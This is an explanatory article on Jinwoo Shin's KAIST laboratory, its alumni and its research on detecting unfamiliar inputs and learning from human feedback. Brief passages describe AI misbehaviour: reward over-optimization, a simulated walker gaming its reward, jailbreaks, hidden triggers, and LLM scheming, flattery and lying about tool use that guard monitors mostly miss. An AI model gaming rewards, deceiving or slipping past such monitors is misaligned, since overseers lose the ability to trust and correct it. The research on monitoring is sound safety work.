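# Jinwoo Shin's students and their work on reliable machine learning

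## The laboratory and where its graduates went

The Algorithmic Intelligence Laboratory (ALIN Lab) is a machine learning research group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) in South Korea. Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The program is now usually a neural network, a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Such programs do well on inputs that resemble their examples but can fail badly on others, without any sign of trouble. From 2017 on, several of the laboratory's students worked on this weakness. Their work produced two tools for detecting unfamiliar inputs, the Mahalanobis detector (2018) and CSI (2020).

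Jinwoo Shin, who runs the laboratory, wrote mostly about applied probability and theoretical computer science before moving to machine learning. According to KAIST's *Jinwoo Shin* page, he received his doctorate in mathematics from MIT in 2010 under Devavrat Shah, with a thesis on how devices can share a communication channel without a central controller. After postdoctoral work at Georgia Tech and IBM, he joined KAIST in autumn 2013 and began to work on the algorithmic foundations of machine learning. He received tenure in June 2019 and an endowed chair in March 2020, according to KAIST's *News* page. He became a full professor in 2022 and received another endowed chair in 2025.

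Shin's first students stayed close to his old field. In 2015 Sejun Park, now at Korea University, and his fellow student Sungsoo Ahn published on belief propagation, a way of solving a large problem by passing messages between its parts. Insu Han, now at KAIST, worked on fast approximations for very large matrices. The group later spent more of its time on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, and in autumn 2018 Shin and all the laboratory's members taught a new course on it. Reliability was one of several lines of work in the group.

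### What "reliable" covers

Jongheon Jeong, who graduated in 2023, has interests in AI safety that include robustness to shifted or altered data, the monitoring of novel inputs, and the alignment of a model's decisions with human values. A related goal is for a model's confidence to match how often it is correct.

An ordinary classifier divides its confidence among the categories it learned and picks the one with the largest share, so a bird-naming phone app pointed at a drone will probably name a bird. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection addresses this problem by recognising inputs that come from a different source than the training data. When the detector has only normal examples to learn from, without category labels, researchers call the task novelty detection. A detector gives every input a score for how unusual it is. Researchers usually measure its quality by AUROC, the chance that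 it scores a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. The result depends a good deal on which unfamiliar inputs the tester picks, because telling a drone from a robin is easier than noticing a thrush that was missing from the training photographs.

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign may lead a car's camera software to read it as a speed limit, though a driver would still recognize it. A detector of unfamiliar objects may well miss the altered sign, because stop signs are familiar. Researchers can test a model's robustness by attacking it with every known method, but someone may later find a better attack. A proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer is stronger,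 though it covers only changes of the specified kind and size. Randomized smoothing, which Jeong worked on as Shin's student, gives guarantees of this sort by classifying many noisy copies of an input and taking the majority answer.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities she gives match how often it rains. For example, it should rain on about seven in ten of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance. A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who said "30%" every morning would be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell which days were more likely to be wet.

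Human preferences need a different approach, since people often cannot write down what they want. A cook whose guests are bad at describing their tastes can still serve them two soups and ask which is better. Similarly, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of an AI system's behaviours, and a reward model learns from the comparisons to predict which behaviour people prefer. The system then trains to score highly on the reward model. The best-known weakness of this method is reward over-optimization. If the guests tended to choose the saltier soup, and the cook keeps adding salt without asking them again, the predicted approval goes up while the soup gets worse.

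A model can meet one of these goals and miss another, for example by withstanding stickers but still being overconfident. *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, a 2023 paper by Jeong, Sihyun Yu, Lee and Shin listed on Hankook Lee's homepage, treats reliability as several quantities to improve together. Preferences are somewhat different from the other goals. Whoever builds a test knows which photographs show drones and which signs carry stickers, and can count how often it rained. There is no such answer key for whether an answer is the one people want, and people disagree about it.

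### The alumni in academia

KAIST's *Members* page lists 14 alumni under academia. Thirteen of them appear to hold faculty posts in Korea, but several entries are out of date. The page lists Sangwoo Mo as a postdoctoral fellow in Michigan, but according to Mo's homepage, Mo has been at Pohang University of Science and Technology (POSTECH) since 2025. It lists Tae-Hyun Oh under POSTECH, but Oh moved to KAIST's School of Computing in 2025. Jaeho Lee, a former postdoc of the group, was promoted from assistant to associate professor at POSTECH in 2026, according to Lee's *curriculum vitæ*. The fourteenth alumnus, Younggyo Seo, went from the laboratory to Dyson and then to Berkeley. According to his homepage, he has been on a robotics team at Amazon since July 2025. The laboratory's page is the only source for Hyeryung Jang's post at Dongguk University, so that entry is slightly less reliable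 than the others.

Sources also disagree on some graduation years. Jeong defended his thesis in June 2023 and gives that year for his doctorate, but the laboratory lists 2024. The table uses the graduate's own date where there is one.

| Name | Doctorate | Path | Present post | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jungseul Ok | 2016 | KTH Stockholm, University of Washington | Associate professor, POSTECH | Learning from few labels |
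| Hyeryung Jang | 2017 | King's College London | Assistant professor, Dongguk University | Not listed |
| Tae-Hyun Oh | 2017 | MIT, Facebook AI Research, POSTECH | Associate professor, KAIST | Computer vision, multimodal perception |
| Kimin Lee | 2020 | UC Berkeley, Google Research | Assistant professor, KAIST | Learning from human feedback |
| Sejun Park | 2020 | Vector Institute | Assistant professor, Korea University | Theory of deep learning |
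| Sungsoo Ahn | 2021 | MBZUAI (Abu Dhabi), POSTECH | Assistant professor, KAIST | Molecules and materials |
| Insu Han | 2021 | Yale, Adobe | Assistant professor, KAIST | Efficient machine learning |
| Jaeho Lee | Postdoc 2019–2022 | POSTECH from 2022, Google 2023–2025 | Associate professor, POSTECH | Efficient machine learning, learning theory |
| Hankook Lee | 2022 | LG AI Research | Assistant professor, Sungkyunkwan University | Data-efficient learning |
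| Sukmin Yun | 2023 | MBZUAI | Assistant professor, Hanyang University | Computer vision |
| Sangwoo Mo | 2023 | University of Michigan | Assistant professor, POSTECH | Multimodal models |
| Younggyo Seo | 2023 | Dyson, UC Berkeley | Applied scientist, Amazon | Robot learning |
| Jongheon Jeong | 2023 | Directly to present post | Assistant professor, Korea University | Robustness and AI safety |
| Jaehyung Kim | 2024 | Carnegie Mellon | Assistant professor, Yonsei University | Language models, alignment |

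Jihoon Tack, a graduate who matters for the reliability work, is missing from the laboratory's alumni list. He completed his doctorate under Shin and is now a senior researcher at Microsoft Research in Redmond, where he works on AI agents that collaborate with people.

Thirteen professors is a large number for one laboratory. The same page lists 17 alumni in industry, most of them with master's degrees. Of the 17 alumni with doctorates, 12 now teach at Korean universities. Four of the 13 professors are back at KAIST and three are at POSTECH. Shin shares the credit for the earliest of them, because Yung Yi also advised Ok and Jang, and In So Kweon also advised Oh.

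Three of the 14 work mainly on reliability. Jeong is the clearest case. Kimin Lee is another, and KAIST's *Researcher Page* lists reinforcement learning from human feedback first among his research areas. Jaehyung Kim is closer to the border because he names alignment alongside adaptation and the general development of language models, but one of his talks in 2026 covered "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safety training, and how to defend against them.

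The largest group, with four people, works on efficiency. Han runs a laboratory for model compression and efficient inference, according to FlexML Lab's *Principal Investigator* page. POSTECH's *People* page lists Jaeho Lee's two keywords as efficient AI and learning theory. Hankook Lee, who moved to Sungkyunkwan University in March 2024 according to SKKU's *Hankook Lee* page, wants to build networks that learn from less data. Ok's recent papers in the computer science bibliography dblp are largely about active learning, which saves effort by having the program help choose which examples people should label.

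Mo, Oh and Yun work on vision and multimodal models. The research directory rndcircle lists Yun at Hanyang since March 2024. Park works on theory, Seo on robotics and Ahn on machine learning for molecules. Jang has no listed subject.

These research areas overlap, and people have moved between them. Jaeho Lee wrote his Illinois dissertation on robustness and generalization guarantees before joining Shin's group, and now works on efficiency. Park, the theorist, co-wrote SmoothMix, a 2021 paper on certified robustness, and in 2025 published a proof about the robustness of networks that run on the rounded numbers real computers use. Mo names reliability as one of three things he hopes to improve in multimodal models. A generous count of alumni in academia who work on reliability could therefore reach five or six, but most of the alumni in academia work mainly on other topics.

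### What would count as influence

A list of graduates' posts shows that a laboratory trained people who found good jobs. It is harder to establish whether its ideas spread with them. The available evidence is continued co-authorship and joint supervision, reuse of a method by researchers with no ties to the laboratory, and new groups that pursue the same agenda.

Some graduates still write papers with Shin. Seo's homepage lists five from 2025, two years after Seo's doctorate. Changyeon Kim, a doctoral student at KAIST, lists both Shin and Kimin Lee as advisers on his homepage. He was first author of *Preference Transformer* (2023), a paper with both of them on modelling human preferences. The alumni also write with one another. Ahn's curriculum vitae includes a 2025 paper with Kimin Lee on the safety of LLM agents, which are large language models that carry out actions in software, such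 as operating a phone or a browser.

Such records prove who was in contact and when, but they are poor evidence of who influenced whom. An author list does not show whose idea a paper was, and in this field the senior researcher listed last may have contributed the central insight or the money and computers. Shin's laboratory also publishes a great deal (it had ten papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 alone), so a shared paper needs no special explanation. Kimin Lee works in the same graduate school as Shin, and colleagues in the same school often supervise students together. One joint paper also does not mean that anyone changed research direction. The paper on agent safety is the only one on that subject among the 52 conference papers in Ahn's CV.

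Lee also worked on human feedback without Shin. Weeks before *Preference Transformer* appeared, he published *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* with eight co-authors, none of them Shin, according to dblp.

Reuse by people outside KAIST who have no tie to a method's inventors is better evidence that the method is useful, because friendship and shared funding cannot explain it. Such ties can be easy to miss, however. One of Han's methods is in Neural Tangents, a Google software library for studying very wide networks, but three of his co-authors on the paper had helped to write the library.

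Actual reuse also has limits as a measure. Researchers often run an older method only as a baseline, to show that theirs does better, and citation counts combine favorable, critical and routine citations. Reuse of a paper doesn't show how much credit belongs to the student, the adviser or any co-authors at other institutions. It also takes years to accumulate. Shin received a Test of Time award from SIGMETRICS, the performance-evaluation community, in 2019 for a 2009 paper, and few of the laboratory's reliability papers are old enough to be judged that way.

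Jeong opened the Trustworthy AI Lab at Korea University in March 2024. Its agenda covers altered inputs, novel inputs and alignment, much like the earlier work of Shin's students. The lab shows that Jeong thought this agenda worth a career and that the university agreed to pay for it, and it will also train students of its own.

The graduates' later work on reliability does not prove that the laboratory led them to it. Students choose their advisers, and one who already cared about robustness had a good reason to pick Shin. Once large language models became popular products, many researchers with no connection to KAIST also took up alignment, and some of the alumni would presumably have done so wherever they had studied. Stronger evidence would be a new group still using and repairing particular methods from Shin's laboratory. Such continuity can exist even when a group's name doesn't suggest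 it. Hankook Lee calls his group the Efficient Learning Lab, but SKKU lists among the group's publications a paper on generating artificial outliers for out-of-distribution detection.

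## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, 2017 to 2020

An image classifier usually ends with a softmax, which turns the network's raw scores into one probability per category, adding up to 100%. The largest probability is taken as the network's confidence, and it can be very high even for an image that fits no category. In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel reported that networks trained on handwritten digits often gave random noise a confidence of 91%. They still proposed using confidence to detect unfamiliar images, by rejecting any image whose confidence falls below a threshold. Unfamiliar images tend to get somewhat lower confidence than ordinary ones, and this rule became the baseline for later methods.

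### The confidence loss

Kimin Lee's first answer was to change the training, so that the classifier would be unsure about unfamiliar images in the first place. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, a paper for the 2018 ICLR conference, presented overconfidence as an AI safety problem. One of their examples was a login system that identifies people by their eyes. They added a second term to the usual training objective:

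E_in[−log P(y|x)] + β · E_out[KL(U ‖ P(y|x))]

The left-hand term is an average over the training images, and it shrinks as the classifier gives more probability to the correct label. The right-hand term is an average over unfamiliar images. It uses KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, to compare the classifier's prediction with U, the uniform distribution, which gives every label the same probability. With ten categories, the ideal prediction for an unfamiliar image is therefore 10% for each. The number β sets the weight of the right-hand term.

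Finding the unfamiliar images is difficult because no collection could cover everything a classifier might receive. Lee and colleagues argued that the most useful ones lie just outside the familiar data. They illustrated this with two clusters of familiar points inside a large square. A classifier trained with 100 unfamiliar points scattered over the whole square remained overconfident in the empty space around the clusters. Drawing the 100 points from a smaller square around the clusters made it confident only on the clusters.

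They generated these borderline images with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. They trained the generator to make images that the discriminator labels as real but the classifier labels with low confidence. These competing goals lead it to produce images at the edge of the familiar data. They trained the classifier and the generator in turns, each using the latest version of the other.

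The authors set the detection threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. For a classifier of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), the new training raised the share of unfamiliar scene photographs it rejected from 46.3% to 98.9%. For a classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the share rose from 14.0% to 39.1%, so it still accepted most of the scenes.

In one experiment, they trained the CIFAR-10 classifier using real house numbers instead of generated images as the unfamiliar examples. It then rejected 99.8% of house numbers but only 10.5% of the scene photographs, fewer than with ordinary training. It had learned to spot house numbers, which is much easier than spotting unfamiliar images in general. Generated images avoided this failure, but the researchers still chose β and other settings using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar test set, which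 somebody deploying a classifier would not have. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) proposed calibrating the detector on familiar images that the classifier gets wrong instead.

### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee's next method left the training alone and worked with any finished classifier. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the network's features, the numbers it computes just before its final layer. They passed every training image through the network and averaged the features f(x) within each class c, which gives the class mean μ_c. They then pooled the deviations of all images from their own class means into one covariance matrix, Σ, which records how widely the features spread and how they vary together. This amounts to fitting one Gaussian,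 a bell curve in many dimensions, to each class, with different centres but the same shape. The score of a new image is

M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance to a class mean. The maximum selects the nearest class, and the minus sign gives familiar inputs higher scores.

Suppose there are two features and one class, with mean (0,0) and Σ = diag(4,1), so the variance is 4 along the first feature and 1 along the second. The points (4,0) and (0,4) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4²/4 = 4 and 4²/1 = 16, because the class varies more along the first feature. Their scores are therefore −4 and −16, and a threshold of −9 would accept the first point and reject the second. If a second class centred at (6,0) is added, the point (4,0) is at a squared distance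 of (−2)²/4 = 1 from its mean, so its score rises to −1. The point (0,4) is at a squared distance of 25 from the new mean, so its score stays at −16.

Lee and colleagues chose Gaussians because of a known mathematical result that if classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax. This does not prove that a softmax network's features are Gaussian, and they wrote only that the features "might" be. As support, they showed that labelling images by the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax.

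Before scoring an image, they also nudged its pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score, which separated familiar from unfamiliar images better. They computed the score at several layers and took a weighted sum. The table gives their results for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, again with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. ODIN, the strongest earlier method, rescales the softmax and also nudges the pixels.

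| Method | House numbers rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis score alone | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis with pixel nudge | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The formula alone did worse than ODIN here, but the additions put it ahead. The full comparison covered two network designs, three training sets (CIFAR-10, the 100-category CIFAR-100 and SVHN) and three unfamiliar sets for each. The complete method came first in every pairing. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, it rejected 90.9% of scene photographs, compared with 45.6% for ODIN.

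The same score also detected adversarial examples. On the Carlini–Wagner attack, one of four tested, it reached an AUROC of 95.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.2% for LID, the best earlier detector. It still reached 93.9% when tuned only on a much simpler attack. However, these attacks were designed to fool only the classifier, and an attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool both.

The best figures again depend on settings tuned with 1,000 images from the same unfamiliar dataset used in the test. Because such images may not be available, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiments using adversarial examples for tuning instead. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the Mahalanobis method's AUROC fell from 98.4% to 84.4%. ODIN's fell further, to 72.0%, so the Mahalanobis method still scored higher, but anyone comparing a newer method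 with "the Mahalanobis result" needs to know which tuning it used.

### Pre-training, with Hendrycks and Mazeika

Lee was also working with researchers outside Korea. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) examined a recent claim that pre-training, or training a network on a large general dataset before the task at hand, mostly just saves time. They accepted that pre-training often does little for ordinary accuracy, and measured its effect on reliability.

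They pre-trained networks on a shrunken version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and then tuned them on CIFAR. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, pre-training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 57.4%, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 87%. To test whether the gain came from seeing more of the same animals, such as dogs and birds, they removed 153 related categories from the ImageNet data, and accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

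Other kinds of reliability also improved. On CIFAR-100, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 13.3 to 3.6 percentage points, and the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images rose from 69.4% to 83.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, the AUROC rose only from 71.8% to 73.9%. Networks also handled wrong labels and rare categories better.

Hendrycks and colleagues cited Lee's Mahalanobis score but used the largest softmax probability to score unfamiliar images. They explained that this baseline is hard to beat without knowing something about the anomalies in the test. They also wrote that researchers had broken nearly all adversarial defences.

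Hendrycks, then at Berkeley, later co-founded the Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika also went to work. Through the paper, one of Shin's students had early contact with people who made AI safety their main occupation. The paper is about image classifiers, though, which are far from the center's concerns today.

### CSI

Unlike the Mahalanobis detector, which needs labelled classes so that it can compute a mean for each, *CSI* ("contrasting shifted instances"; Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) needs only unlabelled normal images. It builds on SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning that makes two altered copies of each image by cropping, mirroring or recolouring it. The network learns to give the two copies codes (lists of numbers) that point in the same direction, and to give other images codes that point elsewhere.

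SimCLR leaves out rotation because rotated copies can make the codes worse for telling categories apart. In CSI, Tack and colleagues brought rotation back, but treated a photograph turned by 90 degrees as a different image from the upright one rather than another copy of it. They also trained the network to predict which of four rotations it had been given. The rotated photographs serve the same purpose as the generated images in Lee's confidence loss, since they are unfamiliar but not so strange that the network learns nothing from them.

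The basic score multiplies two quantities:

s(x) = max over m of sim(z(x_m), z(x)) · ‖z(x)‖

Here z(x) is the code of the new image and the x_m are the training images. The first factor is the similarity in direction between the new image's code and that of the nearest training image, and is at most 1. The second is the length of z(x), which helps because training tends to lengthen the codes of familiar images. If two images have a similarity of 0.9 to their nearest training image, but their codes have lengths 10 and 4, they score 9 and 3.6. The full version repeats this calculation for all four rotations, adds the output of the rotation predictor and averages over random alterations, so it needs several passes through the network for each image.

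In the main test, the network learns from one CIFAR-10 category, such as cars, and must distinguish it from the other nine. CSI's average AUROC over the ten categories was 94.3%. The best earlier result, 90.1%, came from a method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and two co-authors that trains a network to predict how an image has been rotated and shifted. Deep SVDD, an older method, scored 64.8%. CSI did best on cars (99.1%) and worst on cats (86.4%).

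The authors then tried six transformations in both roles. Plain SimCLR, which uses none of the six, scored 87.9%.

| Transformation | Copy counts as the same image | Copy counts as a different image |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Shuffled image parts | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Noise | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Blur | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Blanked-out patch | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Edge filter | 85.0% | 88.3% |

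All six transformations helped when the transformed copy counted as different from the original. Rotation and shuffling helped most, but they also did the most damage when the copy counted as the same. The best transformation depends on the data. Cloth looks much the same whichever way up it is, and on a set of textures, CSI with rotation did worse than plain SimCLR, while CSI with noise did better. Users of CSI therefore have to know what kind of change makes an image abnormal. The paper suggests choosing a transformation by measuring how easily plain SimCLR tells the transformed images from the originals, which requires no outside data.

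Tack and colleagues also found that widely used small versions of the LSUN scenes and of ImageNet contained traces of incorrect resizing, which made them easy to detect as unfamiliar. With all of CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, switching to correctly resized LSUN images lowered CSI's AUROC from 97.5% to 90.3% and an older rotation method's from 89.2% to 77.7%. Lee's Mahalanobis experiments also used small LSUN images. If those images came from the same release, the incorrect resizing helped produce some of his near-perfect results.

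CSI quickly entered the field's reference works. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives it its own entry and repeats the explanation of why the length of the code matters. CSI requires its own training method, which probably limited its later use. Müller and Hein (2025) write in *Mahalanobis++* that practitioners now mostly start from large networks trained by others and cannot easily change that training. A score that works on an already trained network, such as Lee's, has a clear advantage in that setting.

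### Repairs to the Mahalanobis score

Lee's 2018 paper tested its CIFAR networks against house numbers, scenes and Tiny ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet's object photographs include some classes close to CIFAR's, but the paper did not study similar classes as a separate, harder case. Ren, Fort and colleagues, a group mostly at Google, did so in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021). They trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 74.9%, compared with 80.1% for the largest softmax probability. On DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 53.1%, barely better than guessing.

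To find out why, they split the distance into separate directions. Familiar and unfamiliar images differed in the 120 directions along which the features spread most. They looked alike in the many remaining directions, but Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread in each direction, so those directions still added a great deal to the total and obscured the useful part. Their fix was the relative Mahalanobis distance, which fits one more Gaussian to all the training data, ignoring labels, and subtracts the distance to it. In directions where the classes do not differ, the two distances nearly cancel. The AUROC rose to 81.0% on the CIFAR pair and 69.0% on DNA.

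The repair is not always needed. When Ren and colleagues, who cited the pre-training paper, also tested a large pre-trained network tuned on CIFAR-100, the original score reached 94.4% and the relative score 93.1%. Neither score is safe from attack. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) includes the relative score among the strong detectors that small, deliberate changes to an image can defeat.

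Comparisons became fairer once researchers used the same tests. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) reports results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) again found the plain Mahalanobis score weak on the OpenOOD tests with similar classes, with an average AUROC of 68.8%. Adjusting the covariance matrix raised the average to 79.8%.

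Müller and Hein re-examined the Gaussian assumption. They compared two strong image classifiers and found that the more accurate one was much worse at detection with the Mahalanobis score. It accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar images, compared with 31.3% for the other. The more accurate classifier's feature vectors varied in length far more than Gaussian classes would allow. Images with short feature vectors scored as familiar regardless of their content, and a plain black square often produces a short vector. Müller and Hein therefore scale every feature vector to length 1 before computing anything.

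Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five unfamiliar sets, this cut the average share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 52.7% for the largest softmax probability. It helped 41 of the 44 networks, and the rescaled score was the best of all methods on 30. CSI keeps the length as half of its score. The two findings are compatible because CSI's training makes length informative, which is not guaranteed in an ordinary classifier.

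By the time of these comparisons, most researchers had dropped the weighted sum over layers and used only the last features. This largely removed the objection about tuning, since the plain formula has no settings to choose. In 2018 this simpler version had done worse than ODIN on the house numbers. It does better now mainly because the networks have better features.

### From images to language models

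Language models also turn their input into lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer, so the same formula applies to them. An early example is *How is BERT surprised?* (2021), which fits a Gaussian to each layer of the language model BERT to find odd sentences, and cites Lee's paper as a similar method. The distance dates from 1936, so a paper may use it without drawing on Lee's work, but *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) closely resembles his version. It takes a model that screens requests to a chatbot, computes one mean for safe requests and one for unsafe requests with a shared covariance, and flags any request that is far from both means.

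AdaptiveGuard averages the activations of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows how this can fail. If a normal text has token activations of +1 and −1 and a strange one has activations of +5 and −5, both average to zero, so no distance between averages can separate them. The paper replaces the plain average with a learned weighting. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which predicts when a robot controlled by a vision-and-language model is about to fail, computes the distance separately at each token position and keeps the largest.

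Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions where normal inputs vary little, which caused problems for Ren and colleagues but can also help. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how activations change from one layer to the next. Its clearest signs of misbehaviour, such as a hidden trigger planted in the model, appear in directions where normal inputs hardly vary, so the distance magnifies them, as it does the point (0,4) in the example above. Whether the formula suits a task seems to depend on which directions reveal the abnormality, and nobody can be sure of that beforehand.

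Tests of such detectors on language models have given mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. They fitted detectors only to easy, correct cases, then used them to look for faulty cases among harder questions. The Mahalanobis score averaged an AUROC of 81.6% on one model and 74.1% on a more capable one. Detection was easy on arithmetic, but on questions about city populations the average AUROC across all their detectors fell from 90.9% for the first model to 49.4%, no better than guessing, for the second.

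Johnston and colleagues also note that in 2022 Anthropic researchers used a simplified relative Mahalanobis score to reject harmful or unusual requests while training an assistant. In Johnston's experiments, that version did worse than the plain Mahalanobis score, but Ren and colleagues had found the opposite with images.

The test closest to present-day safety practice is in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), by Feng, Srivastava and colleagues at Berkeley. They trained guard models, which read a chatbot's conversations and flag unsafe ones. They kept seven kinds of failure out of the training data, including scheming, extreme flattery and lying about using software tools. With the threshold set for few false alarms, the guard model alone caught 39% of these failures on average. This rose to 45% when they added a Mahalanobis detector,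 for which they cite Lee's 2018 paper, and a measure of how improbable the text is.

That gain was larger than the one from a guard model with 20 times as many parameters, and it came without using any examples of the new failures. More than half of those failures still went undetected. Harmless conversations can also be unusual, so Feng and colleagues included some translated into Swahili to measure how often the detector flags a conversation only because its language is unexpected.

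## Kimin Lee's work on human feedback and AI agents, 2020 to 2026

After his doctorate in 2020, Kimin Lee went to Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher with Pieter Abbeel. He had built detectors for unfamiliar inputs, and he now worked on how to tell a machine what people want. In reinforcement learning, an agent (here, a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and somebody first has to write a formula for the reward. That formula can reward the wrong behavior. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on the reward from a standard benchmark, and it earned the maximum score while walking on one leg.

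### Learning from comparisons

The alternative is human feedback. PEBBLE builds on a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues had extended to deep networks in 2017, in which a person compares two short clips of the agent's behaviour. The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number, and the sum over the clip, R, predicts the choice:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the sums are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person picks the first clip is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the difference between the sums matters, so 12 and 11 also give 73%, while 3 and 1 give 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns a higher probability to the choices people made. If the person picks the clip rated at 73%, the penalty is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the person picks the other clip, the penalty is 1.31 and the correction is larger. People compare new clips as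 the agent's behaviour changes.

PEBBLE reduces the need for human labels in two ways. First, Lee and his co-authors let the agent explore for 10,000 steps before asking for any labels, because an agent moves at random at the start of training and clips of random movement are hard to compare. While exploring, the agent earns a bonus for reaching situations far from those it has already met. The bonus comes from earlier research on exploration, though it resembles the novelty scores in Lee's doctoral work.

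The second saving comes from reusing old experience. Christiano's method learned only from fresh experience, because changes to the reward model outdate the rewards for older experience. PEBBLE keeps everything the agent has done and recalculates all the rewards whenever the reward model changes.

On three simulated walking tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons did as well as the same learning algorithm given the true reward. The older method did worse than its own learning algorithm given the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. In these tests, a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons in place of a human, without error. The researchers also acted as trainers themselves, comparing one-second clips for at most an hour. They taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, a four-legged one to wave a front leg with 200, and the walker to use both legs,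 also with 200.

### Joint papers with Shin's laboratory

PEBBLE came from three researchers at Berkeley. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) extended it at KAIST, where Jongjin Park and Younggyo Seo worked with Shin. Lee, the last author, was still at Berkeley. SURF has the reward model label pairs of clips that no person has seen, and training uses such a label only if the model's confidence in it exceeds 99% (99.9% on some tasks). SURF also trims the clips slightly at random, on the assumption that a person would still make the same choice. With a few hundred comparisons, again answered by a program instead of a person, SURF reached a success rate of about 100% on a robot-arm task where PEBBLE reached about 50%.

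The baseline method for detecting unfamiliar images also used a confidence threshold, but Park and colleagues took theirs from image classifiers that learn from partly labelled data. The similarity is therefore weak evidence of a link between their work and the laboratory's detectors.

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) replaces the sum of rewards R with a weighted sum Σ wₜrₜ, in which the model gives each moment a weight w as well as a reward r. An unweighted sum counts every moment equally, but a person who sees a robot walk well and then fall over will probably remember the fall. The model also lets the reward for a moment depend on everything before it in the clip.

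This time real people made the comparisons. On simulated mazes, agents trained with the new model scored 49.4 on average, compared with 20.2 for the standard model and 58.8 for agents given the true reward. On walking and hopping tasks, the corresponding scores were 83.7, 62.4 and 84.4. The gain on robot-arm tasks was small (74.7 compared with 72.8), which suggests the weighting matters less there.

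By then Lee was at Google Research. Changyeon Kim, the first author, is the doctoral student who names both Shin and Lee as advisers. KAIST students led both joint papers, but the method they improved had come from Berkeley, so the laboratory was using ideas from its own graduate.

### Image generators

At Google, Lee applied human feedback to programs that generate images from written prompts. In 2023 these programs often got details wrong, such as the number of dogs. For *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023), Lee, Liu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to make 27,528 images from prompts specifying a number, a colour, a background or a combination of these. People then judged whether each image matched its prompt. They accepted 70% of the images from colour-only prompts but 34% of those from counting-only prompts.

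The reward model learned to predict these marks and to tell the true prompt from altered versions, such as "red dog" from "blue dog" and "green dog". The researchers then trained the generator on its own images, giving more weight to those with high rewards, and mixed in ordinary training images to keep the results natural.

Nine raters compared the tuned generator with the original on each of 120 prompts. In half of the comparisons, at least seven raters thought the tuned generator matched the prompt better. The authors reported an improvement of up to 47%. Image quality fell somewhat. On a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, the score rose from 14.0 to 16.8, and to 26.6 without the other training images. Some pictures came out with garish colours, probably because similar ones had received good marks for matching their prompts.

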